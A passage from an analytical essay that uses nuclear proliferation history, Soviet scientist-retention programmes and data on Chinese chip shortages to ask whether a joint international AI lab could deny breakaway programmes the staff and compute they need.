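Miller accepts that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks political obstacles offset this advantage. Foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies learn a lot about a country with a nuclear power programme, which makes a weapons programme harder to hide. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because most countries with reactors depend on imported fuel and equipment.

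A joint AI lab might affect its members in both ways. Other governments would know many of each member's best researchers and might notice if several stopped coming. A member caught running a secret programme could also lose access to the lab's models. But a secret programme that already had chips and trained people would not depend on the lab for anything as hard to replace as reactor fuel. Miller also says he is not testing whether nuclear know-how in general leads to weapons, since nobody can build a bomb without some. His results make Brown and Kaplow's warning less alarming, but they don't contradict it.

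### The leavers nobody remembers

Histories of nuclear weapons cover Fuchs and Khan at length, but give very little space to the scientists who learned similar things and never helped anyone build a bomb. About half the staff of the Montreal Laboratory were Canadian. After the war Canada built what was for a time the world's most powerful research reactor, and could have produced plutonium for weapons, but it never made a bomb of its own. Judging the laboratory only by what Goldschmidt and Kowarski did for France would leave out most of the people who worked there.

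The United States trained far more foreigners than the Montreal Laboratory did. GAO's *Difficulties in Determining if Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979) examined, at Congress's request, whether this training was spreading nuclear weapons. Government facilities had trained several thousand people under Atoms for Peace, the American programme to share civil nuclear technology. The training was all unclassified, but a few hundred of them learned about sensitive subjects such as uranium enrichment. Over 22 years, a few dozen foreigners also took part in unclassified research on these subjects at three national laboratories.

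GAO concluded that nobody could accurately estimate how much the training had contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons, because the government lacked the data and had no way to learn what the trainees or their countries intended. But the results were much less dire than many people had feared. American arms control officials expected about 40 countries to have enough material for at least a few bombs by 1985. By Miller's count, only seven countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1954, and some of them relied mainly on training from elsewhere.

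Judging by these numbers, only a small minority of a joint lab's former staff would probably join a breakaway programme. If the lab in the invented example has 9,000 people and replaces the 4% who leave each year, it loses 360 people a year. A breakaway programme that recruited one in 100 of them would gain about 36 people in ten years. That is far short of the 100 defectors it needs to fill its ranks, but it is twice the number of core contributors to DeepSeek's R1. So even if very few of the lab's staff defected, they could still provide all the leaders a rival needed.

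Other omissions make past leaks look rarer than they were. The public did not learn about Hall until the 1990s, and historians identified another Soviet source at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. Some spies may still be unknown. A scientist like Wang, who broke no rules, would not appear on a list of spies however much he helped a weapons programme.

The famous cases can also make a joint project look more responsible for later nuclear programmes than it was, because those programmes had other expertise to draw on. Britain had Frisch and Peierls, China had physicists from half a dozen foreign universities, and Pakistan had engineers who could probably have developed a basic centrifuge in time. A fair estimate of a leaver's contribution is the time it saved the new programme, and the best-studied case, Soviet espionage, suggests one to two years. That could be a serious loss for a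 lab whose lead over its rivals was about that long.

### Would walls and vetting have stopped them?

Khan is the easiest case. Hymans, drawing on a book by David Albright, argues that Khan's career as a spy would have ended almost as soon as it began if his Dutch employers had followed their own basic security rules. The joint project's weak point was a subcontractor. A joint AI lab would have many subcontractors, from data-centre builders to firms that supply expert feedback, and its members would have to apply the same rules to all of them.

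Vetting might also have caught Fuchs. British security officials had reports that he was a communist before they cleared him, and the Americans relied on their judgement. But the officials knew that the project needed theorists as good as him. Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos, so there was little in his past to investigate. A security clearance also doesn't guarantee where someone will work later. The Washington Times (2022) reports that at least one of the scientists who returned to China after working at Los Alamos had held a top-secret clearance for nuclear information.

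The information barriers between teams that Brundage suggests for a joint AI lab would have limited what some of these people could take. The Americans used such barriers against their own allies, and their rules on plutonium left the British with a lot to work out for themselves. But the chemists in Montreal solved part of the problem anyway. Fuchs worked on the design of the plutonium bomb, so barriers could not have kept its secrets from him without stopping him from doing his job. Neither barriers nor vetting would have made any difference to Wang or Jafar, because the foreign laboratories where they worked had no weapons secrets to protect.

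The Manhattan Project also shows the drawbacks of such measures. The Montreal Laboratory's reactor team first worked in Cambridge, and several scientists wanted to move it to the United States. But only one of its six senior members was British, and American officials, worried about security, did not want so many scientists from other countries. Partly for this reason, the team went to Canada instead, where for more than a year it lacked the American materials it needed. Canada's first reactor started up in September 1945, just after the war ended.

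British experts on uranium enrichment suffered a similar delay. By the time the Quebec Agreement let them work with the American companies, the companies' schedules were too tight for the major changes they proposed. At Los Alamos, General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, first wanted the British to work as a separate group, with their own leader assigning tasks. He soon let them join the laboratory's ordinary teams instead, which made them more useful but also let Fuchs learn more.

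Similar measures could damage trust between the members of a joint lab. When GAO asked officials at the American national laboratories about restricting foreigners, they warned that controls on all research with a possible indirect use in weapons would seriously harm science, and said that immigrants who hoped to become citizens had done much of the work. At a joint AI lab, the researchers barred from some projects might be citizens of a government that was helping to fund the lab. If they could not see what their colleagues were doing, their government would have less reason to believe that the lab was keeping its promises.

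Some joint projects have avoided the problem by sharing only what their members could safely learn. From 1994 to 2005, American and Russian nuclear scientists worked together to protect warheads and bomb material from accidents and theft. They agreed security guidelines in advance and shared procedures and general techniques rather than weapon designs. Intelsat, the satellite consortium, taught engineers in many countries to build ground stations, but it kept launches under central control because countries could have adapted launch sites for missiles.

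A joint institute for AI safety could copy these arrangements fairly easily, by letting its staff study and test models without teaching them how to train one. A lab that built frontier models would have more trouble, because the people it most needed to trust would be learning what a breakaway programme would need to know.

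## Whether a good job keeps scientists out of dangerous programmes

Former staff of a joint lab would keep their knowledge, but the lab might make them, and people who never worked there, less willing to help a breakaway programme. That would lower s, the share of outsiders who would join. Halving s in the original example would cut the programme's candidates from 50 to 25, the same reduction as hiring half of the 1,000 people still outside the lab. Governments have tried to lower s by offering people better work, most ambitiously in the former Soviet Union.

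### Paying weapons scientists for peaceful work

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its institutes employed an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists. State funding for science fell by 75% over the next three years. *From Crisis to Transition*, a study based on focus groups with Russian nuclear physicists, reports that the director of the country's second-largest nuclear research centre killed himself in 1996, when his staff had not been paid for more than five months.

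Western governments feared that people in this position would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began funding projects in 1994, and a sister centre in Ukraine followed a year later.

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, explains how the centres worked. A team of scientists proposed a civilian project, such as a cancer drug or a way to clean up pollution. Their own government had to approve it and certify that they had worked on weapons. American officials then checked the proposal for scientific merit and possible military uses, and recommended against it if fewer than half the scientists were senior weapons specialists. The centres paid participants directly into their personal bank accounts.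 Senior scientists got $20–22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4.

The American-funded projects paid well for part-time work. About 6,500 senior scientists worked on them in 2000, three-quarters of them for four and a half months or less. They did this work at their own institutes, and the agreements gave auditors no right to track what they did for the rest of the year.

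The US Department of Energy ran a similar programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired institutes with American companies in the hope of creating permanent private jobs. By April 2007 the department reported that it had supplemented the pay of more than 16,770 people. The ISTC was larger. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) counts about 74,000 participants in its projects, which cost more than $860 million. In its *Fact Sheets*, the ISTC puts its research grants up to 2017 at $569.4 million, shared among more than 76,000 scientists, an average of about $7,500 each.

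### Who would have worked in Iran or North Korea

In 1998, Victor Alessi and Ronald Lehman credited the ISTC with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home, in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*. But the first systematic comparison of scientists who took part in such programmes with those who did not came only in 2005, when Ball and Gerber published a survey from 2002 and 2003 in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*.

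Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. The atomic energy ministry refused access to its own institutes, so the sample leaves out the people most central to the nuclear weapons programme. Ball and Gerber asked respondents whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. According to the State Department's *Nonproliferation of WMD Expertise*, the question referred to working there for a year or more.

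About a fifth of the scientists surveyed would consider it. A Wilson Center summary of a talk Ball gave in December 2004 puts the share at 21% overall, 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not. These figures are best treated as approximate, because half the sample had received a grant and the shares for the two groups therefore average 18.5%, not 21%. Women, older scientists and people in or near Moscow were less willing than others. Experience of weapons research made no difference.

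Ball concluded that the programmes worked. The State Department had paid for the survey to evaluate them, which is a reason to examine the finding closely but not to dismiss it.

The scientists who won Western grants may already have been less willing to go to Iran. They had chosen to apply to Western funders, had probably done research that foreigners admired, and may have had more contacts and better prospects abroad. After 1999 Congress also barred the Department of Energy from paying any scientist found to have had contact about weapons with a country of concern. Such a rule would produce a gap between grant holders and others even if the grants changed nobody's mind.

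*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a conference paper on the survey, reports that grants from Russian sources did not make scientists less willing to work in these countries. If the gap existed only because good scientists win grants, it should have appeared among scientists with Russian grants too, which suggests that more than ability was involved. Western grants may have worked by giving people foreign colleagues and a reputation they could lose. But scientists who already liked the West may have been more likely to apply for Western grants.

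### What people did

Scientists who say they would consider a job may not take it. A fifth of even 30,000 senior scientists would be 6,000 people, and there is no sign that anything like that number left for these four countries. In *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), Glenn Schweitzer, who knew the Russian institutes well, wrote that few weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen.

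Schweitzer reports that two people he interviewed knew about half a dozen colleagues who had travelled to Iran, and that salary offers of $5,000 a month seemed clear enough. That is roughly ten times what the ISTC paid a senior scientist for a full month, so the ISTC did not keep people at home by outbidding Iran. It may have paid them enough to live on, so that they could refuse a job they disliked. Many would perhaps have refused anyway. They had families and wanted to keep using their own language, and most of those surveyed supported limits on the right of weapons researchers to work abroad.

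No similar country went without the programmes, so there is nothing to compare Russia with. GAO has acknowledged to Congress that it is inherently hard to assess how aid affected scientists' motives. Departures are also hard to count. A Pentagon adviser quoted in *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, said that about 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. One former director, Igor Domaradskij, wrote in his memoir that in March 1992 he was so desperate for work that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The ISTC funded its first project two years later.

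Scientists could also pass on their skills without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) thought the main danger had shifted from emigration to the training of foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A survey question about moving to Iran would miss a lecturer who taught Iranians in Russia. Similarly, an AI researcher with a well-paid job could still advise a breakaway programme over the internet in her spare time.

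### Grants of $500

A private programme offers better evidence on what money can do. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to support Soviet science. His foundation first gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists who applied and had published at least three articles in recognised journals since 1988.

The rule created something close to an experiment. A scientist with articles in 1988, 1991 and 1992 qualified, while one with articles in 1987, 1991 and 1992 did not, although the two were probably similar. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists on either side of this cutoff. Not everyone who qualified applied, so she scaled up the differences to estimate the effect on those who received the money.

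Scientists who narrowly missed the grant published an average of 3.5 articles between 1994 and 2002. Receiving it added about 4.8 articles and raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 by 41 percentage points, from about 50%. The published version of the study (2017) also finds that the grants more than doubled publications and kept people in science.

The grant's effect depended on what other jobs and funding were available. Outside Moscow, it made scientists much more likely to stay in research. In Moscow, where private employers paid better and other funders were easier to reach, it had no clear effect.

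Among Moscow scientists who remained in research, the grant cut the share who moved abroad by an estimated 32 percentage points. That estimate is too large to take literally, since only about 10% of scientists just below the grant's cutoff emigrated, but the grant may still have reduced emigration. It made no clear difference outside Moscow. The foundation also gave the best scientists an extra $1,000 to share among their research teams, and these scientists became 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Ganguli thinks the money kept them productive long enough for foreign employers to stay interested.

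The scientists in the study were basic researchers rather than weapons designers, and the study does not separate those who went to the West from those who went to Iran. It does show that a small sum can keep people in their profession when they have almost no other income, but does much less for people with alternatives. It also suggests that support that improves a scientist's record may make it easier for someone else to hire her.

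### Who received the money

A programme can lower s only if it pays people who might otherwise have helped a dangerous project. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that the Department of Energy often paid others. GAO examined payments to 6,453 people on 97 projects:

| Finding | People | Share of those paid |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction | 3,472 | 54% |
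| Born in 1970 or later, so probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons | 972 | 15% |

Those who claimed no weapons experience received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. On one project, the department reviewed a list of 27 people but paid 152. An American laboratory official was confident that another project supported former biological weapons scientists. But the project's Russian leader told GAO that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work, and the department cancelled the project.

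Checking was difficult because Russia did not want to identify its weapons experts. Governments also decided which proposals to put forward, and four biological institutes run by the Russian defence ministry never submitted any to the ISTC. So the scientists the West most wanted to reach were among the easiest for their government to keep out. A joint AI lab that relied on member states to nominate their own experts would have the same problem.

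The money also helped weapons institutes recruit. Officials at ten of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO visited said it had let them hire and keep younger scientists. In the staffing condition, the programme was intended to lower s but was also raising R, the number of newly qualified people. Officials at 14 of the institutes saw little danger that staff would leave for countries of concern, and many of them worried more about losing people to the United States and Western Europe.

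Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, told The Moscow Times that by supporting weapons institutes the ISTC had probably undone whatever good it did (*Kremlin quits 1bln aid for weapons program*). In 2008 Congress discovered that some institutes receiving American aid were also working on Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr. Matthew Bunn of Harvard called the ISTC a lifeline for people who might have grown desperate in the 1990s. Both could be right about different years. The case for the payments was strong when laboratories could not pay wages, but much weaker by 2007, when one Ukrainian institute had just renovated its building with a marble foyer.

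Governments can lose interest in paying scientists not to sell their weapons knowledge while the scientists still have it. Russia announced in August 2010 that it would leave the ISTC, which moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026) reports that the United States also withdrew from the sister centre in Ukraine in January 2026.

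### German rocket engineers in Egypt

In the Soviet case, nobody can tell how many people would have left. In Egypt, the scientists had already joined the programme that other governments feared, and most later quit.

Around 1960, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, began hiring German engineers to build rockets that could reach Israel. Some had worked on the V-2, Germany's Second World War missile. The Allies had banned rocket work in Germany after the war, and West Germany still had little of it, so Egypt offered the engineers a chance to practise their profession as well as good pay. In July 1962 Egypt launched several rockets in public.

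Israel responded with a campaign of intimidation. In September 1962 Heinz Krug, who ran a company in Munich that bought parts for the rockets, disappeared. In November a parcel bomb badly injured the secretary of Wolfgang Pilz, one of the leading engineers, and another bomb killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. Early in 1963 a gunman in Germany tried and failed to kill Hans Kleinwächter, a guidance specialist. That March, Swiss police arrested two men working for Israel who had threatened the daughter of another engineer, Paul Goercke. The scandal embarrassed the Israeli government, and the head of its intelligence service resigned.

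West Germany used gentler methods. Eugen Sänger, the most eminent of the experts, gave up his work for Egypt by the end of 1961, before the attacks, because the government in Bonn pressured him and he stood to lose his position in Stuttgart. Parliament later discussed a law against helping foreign weapons programmes but never passed one. From about 1964, officials and companies instead offered the engineers attractive jobs at home. Pilz left Egypt in 1965, and most of the others left within a few years.

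The timing gives some support to the view that job offers drew the engineers away, since most of them stayed through the worst of the violence and left after they had other jobs to go to. But Israeli agents went on sending threats, and an engineer who had seen a colleague's secretary maimed might have accepted an offer he would once have turned down. Egypt was also running short of foreign currency, partly because of its war in Yemen, and the rockets still had no reliable guidance system. The offers probably worked as well as they did because the engineers were frightened and the project was going badly.

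The case is nevertheless one of the best examples supporting the brain drain argument. Egypt depended on a small group of foreigners and had not trained enough people to replace them, so their departure did lasting damage. Egypt later bought its long-range missiles from the Soviet Union.

The founders of a joint lab could do most of what West Germany did. They could find the leaders of a breakaway programme and offer them respectable work. They could not decently copy Israel, and we can't tell from the Egyptian case how many engineers would have accepted the offers if nobody had threatened them.

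### Operation Paperclip and its Soviet counterpart

The United States had hired scientists on a larger scale after 1945, both to use their skills and to keep them from the Soviet Union. Operation Paperclip brought over more than 1,600 German specialists, according to *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025). They included Wernher von Braun, the most famous rocket engineer, and more than 100 of his colleagues.

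The Soviet Union got the German specialists who were left. The most valuable was Helmut Gröttrup, a senior guidance engineer who had worked under von Braun. The Americans had also offered him a contract, but he would have had to leave his family behind. The Soviet authorities let him stay in Germany and run a rocket institute there, with good pay and rations. They abandoned this approach in October 1946, when, according to a historian quoted by Rehman, Soviet troops put about 3,000 German specialists and their families on trains heading east and allowed no objections.

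In 1948 the Soviet Union flew its own copy of the V-2. By the mid-1950s most of the German rocket engineers had gone home, after years of working apart from the main Soviet design teams. In August 1957 a Soviet team under Sergei Korolev tested the world's first intercontinental missile.

Paperclip therefore gave the United States a great deal but denied the Soviet Union little. Korolev and his colleagues were able engineers before any Germans arrived, and the Soviet Union had captured parts, documents and enough of von Braun's staff to explain them. Capturing von Braun as well might have sped up the Soviet programme, but by a few years at most.

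The staffing condition counts only people who are willing to join, but the trains also show that the Soviet government did not need willing recruits. Rehman notes that hundreds of German scientists worked on its nuclear programme near Sukhumi, and the captives who perfected the gas centrifuge had not chosen the job. Forced labour may suit AI research badly, since the research is easy to sabotage and depends on initiative, but the centrifuge shows that forced labour does not always fail.

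### Jobs at home or jobs abroad

The ISTC paid people to stay where they were, whereas a joint lab would usually ask them to move. Most of the cases above suggest that offers of work at home are more effective. The ISTC reached tens of thousands of people partly because none of them had to leave their families or learn a new language. West Germany's offers brought engineers back to their own country. Gröttrup turned down America for a job near home.

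Paying scientists to work in their home countries also avoids teaching them anything dangerous. A physicist who spent three years on an ISTC project learned about cancer drugs or reactor safety, and her knowledge of weapons slowly went out of date. A joint lab that built frontier models might lower s, but it would make each person who did defect more valuable to a rogue programme.

Recruiting scientists from abroad carries its own risk if the host later forces them out. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket expert at the California Institute of Technology, served the US government during the Second World War. After false accusations of spying, the United States expelled him in 1955, and he then founded China's missile programme. A joint lab that recruited Chinese researchers and later dismissed them in a security scare could repeat the mistake.

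But the Soviet programmes had an advantage that a joint lab often would not. They were designed to keep Russia's scientists from helping other countries build weapons. Russia already had the bomb and didn't want its scientists in Iran either, so it agreed to let foreigners pay them. Iran would never have let the United States pay Iranian nuclear scientists to study pollution. If a breakaway AI programme belongs to the researchers' own government, outsiders can't easily fund other work for them in that country, and helping them leave may be the only way to keep them out of the programme.

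Governments can miss that chance. Rehman writes that more than 100,000 IT specialists left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They had already decided to go, which is usually the hardest part. But most settled in neighbouring countries and Central Asia, largely because Europe and the United States would not give them visas, and Russia later tempted many back with cheap mortgages and exemption from military service.

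The better design therefore depends on which kind of state the lab's founders fear. Funding posts in researchers' home countries suits the case of a wealthy state that tries to hire from abroad, because the researchers' own governments would want to help. If the founders fear a large country with its own experts, the lab would have to offer those experts jobs abroad, and could hire only those whom their government allowed to leave.

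### Researchers with other options

Russian physicists in 1993 were willing to consider working for Iran partly because they were poor, and a few thousand dollars could change that. AI researchers at the leading companies are in a very different position, because they already earn more than any grant programme could pay. Those who would still join a breakaway programme are more likely to be motivated by ambition, loyalty to a country, dislike of the joint lab's rules or an enormous offer, and another good job does little about the first three. Ganguli's results for Moscow, where a grant did not clearly affect whether people stayed in science, are a better guide to these researchers than her results for the provinces.

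A joint AI lab would also cost far more for each person it influenced. If the grants caused the whole gap in Ball and Gerber's survey, every 100 grants changed about 13 people's answers. At the ISTC's average of $7,500 a person, each changed answer cost about $58,000. If governments had to pay AI researchers $300,000 a year for the same effect, each changed answer would cost about $2.3 million a year. That is still little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but the estimate assumes that a job would influence well-paid researchers as much as the grants influenced poor ones.

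The comparison with Soviet scientists would be closer if governments shut down frontier development outside the lab. Thousands of researchers might then lose their work at once, though few would fall into poverty. In that respect they would be more like the German rocket engineers. The Allies had barred those engineers from the only work they were trained to do, and some went to Egypt to do it. Such people care less about money than about having interesting work. A research post with plenty of compute could retain many of them, while a well-paid but dull post checking documents might retain very few.

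Other researchers work outside the rich companies, in countries where university salaries are low and chips are scarce. They resemble the provincial scientists in Ganguli's study, and modest grants might well affect their choices. Most have never trained a frontier model, so they matter less as potential leaders of a breakaway programme than as recruits its leaders would train.

A good job therefore seems most likely to keep people who are short of money or worthwhile work, and least likely to keep the committed few. Even the more favourable figure from Russia, 12% among grant holders, would be far too high if that share of AI researchers actually left. Among 1,000 people outside the lab, it would give a breakaway programme 120 candidates, more than twice as many as in the original example. The Russian record suggests that far fewer would actually go, but a programme that mainly lacks leaders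 may need only a few people.

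## Whether chips and AI researchers matter more than people

The staffing condition covers only people. A breakaway programme might hire all the staff it needs and still fail because it lacks chips. Another might have too few staff but make up for it with models that anyone can download, or with AI agents that do research tasks. The more common such cases are, the less a joint lab would achieve by hiring most of the world's experts.

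### Skilled teams without enough chips

A team needs chips long before it trains its final model. Researchers rarely know in advance which changes to a model will help, so they try many and keep the few that work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for the final training runs of its products, and the rest for experiments and other training that never reached the public. Chinese companies seem to have a similar ratio. A team with good ideas and few chips has to test them slowly, or on models too small to show whether the ideas work.

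China is the best test of how much chips matter, because it has skilled researchers, as DeepSeek showed, but far fewer chips than the United States. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips in November 2026 and had cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects it to reach the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028. Its present capacity is about 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

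Chips, rather than electricity, hold China back. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Chinese chips for the same power, so a Chinese data centre with the same electricity supply as an American one would have only 40% of its compute. Huawei also lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, which is one reason Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

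Many Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for rentals above the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, is especially exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its foreign compute, and that the company doesn't think data centres in China could make up the shortfall.

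Moonshot would have the same staff as before, so a delay like that would be good evidence of how much chips matter to a skilled team. For now, the delay is one unnamed person's forecast about the effect of a rule that is a few weeks old, and Moonshot is also looking for compute in Europe. Other companies may suffer less. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its chips, and Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

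So far, the chip shortage has slowed China less than one would expect from the number of chips it has. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that the institute would expect a lead of about 13 months from the difference in compute alone.

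A 16-fold advantage can amount to a lead of only about 13 months because the field moves very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, that makes a 12- to 15-fold improvement every year, so a 16-fold gap is worth roughly one year of progress. Chinese companies then recover about half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to the technique.

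A joint lab that sold access to its models could leak know-how in the same way, even if no employees left. But it could also limit the leak. According to a Business Times source, Zhipu's next flagship model is late partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation.

The Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier partly because their compute keeps growing. A breakaway programme whose chip supply was frozen would fall further behind every year, however good its staff were.

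Having plenty of chips does not guarantee success either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model needs, and judges that three of them have little to show for it. One of the three is Meta, whose poor results the newsletter attributes to dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership. This fits Hymans's account of nuclear programmes that had the necessary equipment and scientists but were poorly managed.

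### How far good ideas stretch scarce chips

Talented researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by finding methods that need fewer of them. In November 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match ones with two to three trillion parameters.

OpenAI's history also suggests that methods matter a great deal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, examines the company's figures for how well its models predict text after pretraining, the stage that builds their basic abilities. He notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. Those stages also use a lot of compute,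 so ideas alone don't explain the progress.

Efficiency gains may be smaller for programmes with few chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, who found that better pretraining algorithms made compute 2.5 times as useful each year at the scale of frontier models, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Limits on chips could therefore hold back a small programme for longer than if efficiency tripled each year. With 1.5-fold yearly gains, it would take more than 11 years before a training run of 10²² FLOP could match one of today's runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with about four years with threefold gains. A breakaway programme that had to stay small might therefore benefit much less from the world's discoveries than the joint lab would.

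But a secret programme has no customers to serve, so it could devote more of its chips to research. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that chip shortages hurt Chinese companies most when they had to serve customers. Within days of Kimi K2's launch, Moonshot's users complained about how slow it was.

### Colleagues or experiments

Economists have tried to measure whether researchers or compute limit AI progress more. The answer depends on how easily a lab can replace one with the other. With fewer chips, a good team might design its experiments more carefully and run them on smaller models. But if the only way to learn whether an idea works is a large, expensive test, careful design won't help much.

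Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a lab's research effort, F, with a standard formula from economics:

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × H^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is the lab's research compute, H is its number of researchers, and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the important term. When σ is well above 1, a lab can fairly easily replace chips with people or people with chips. When σ is close to 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and extra researchers add nothing without more of it.

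To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper over those years relative to researchers' pay. If labs can easily substitute compute for researchers, they should have bought far more compute per employee as its relative price fell. They did, which gives an estimate of 2.58.

Frontier models also grew enormously between 2014 and 2024, so a realistic experiment came to need much more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model, in which labs buy near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute. With this model, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

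For a joint lab, the difference between these estimates is large. Suppose chip controls leave a breakaway programme with a tenth of the joint lab's compute, and that chips and people have equal weight in the formula. The programme's research effort, as a share of the lab's, would be:

| The programme's resources compared with the lab's | Easy to substitute (σ = 2.58) | Impossible to substitute (σ = 0) |
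|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the chips, equal numbers of people | 46% | 10% |
| Equal numbers of chips, a tenth of the people | 46% | 10% |
| A tenth of both | 10% | 10% |

If chips and researchers can easily substitute for each other, hiring away nine-tenths of the programme's researchers cuts its effort from 46% to 10%, so the joint lab would make chip controls much more effective. If they can't substitute for each other at all, hiring the researchers away changes nothing, because the programme already had more researchers than its chips could support.

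Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations from four companies, and their staff numbers include people who do no research. They also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its compute for experiments implies a far higher ratio. A change in the true ratio over the years would distort the results, especially those of the second model, but a constant ratio other than a third would not. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

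They suggest a cheaper approach: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. OpenAI has done something somewhat similar. For *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their best AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If staff consider those two losses equally bad, compute seems to matter somewhat more than people at OpenAI, though people still matter a lot. The question was hypothetical, however, and OpenAI has an unusually large number of chips. A programme with few would presumably value them more.

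### What anyone can download

A breakaway programme can get a capable model without training one. Companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Estimates of how far these models lag behind the best closed ones vary with the test:

- On a general index of ability, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three.
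- In hacking and other cyber skills, Britain's government AI institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for October.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

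The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen. All these figures compare open models with released closed models. OpenAI already has a stronger unreleased model, so open models' lag behind the frontier is longer than the one measured here.

A few engineers can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and adapt it to their own purpose. If a model of that quality is already dangerous, a rogue programme might need only five or ten people, so the need for staff would hardly limit it.

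Nobody learns how to build the next model just by downloading the current one. The developers may withhold the training data, the code and the records of failed experiments. A programme that wanted to go beyond what it could download would still need experienced people and many chips.

A joint lab with a legal monopoly would presumably stop its members from releasing new open-weight models. Old models would still circulate, but outsiders would fall further behind as the lab improved. Because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, this would work only if China joined or stopped the releases for its own reasons. Otherwise, breakaway programmes could keep using Chinese researchers' work without hiring them.

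### Research by AI agents

AI agents are beginning to do the work of researchers too. OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help, and sorts the tasks by how long a person would take:

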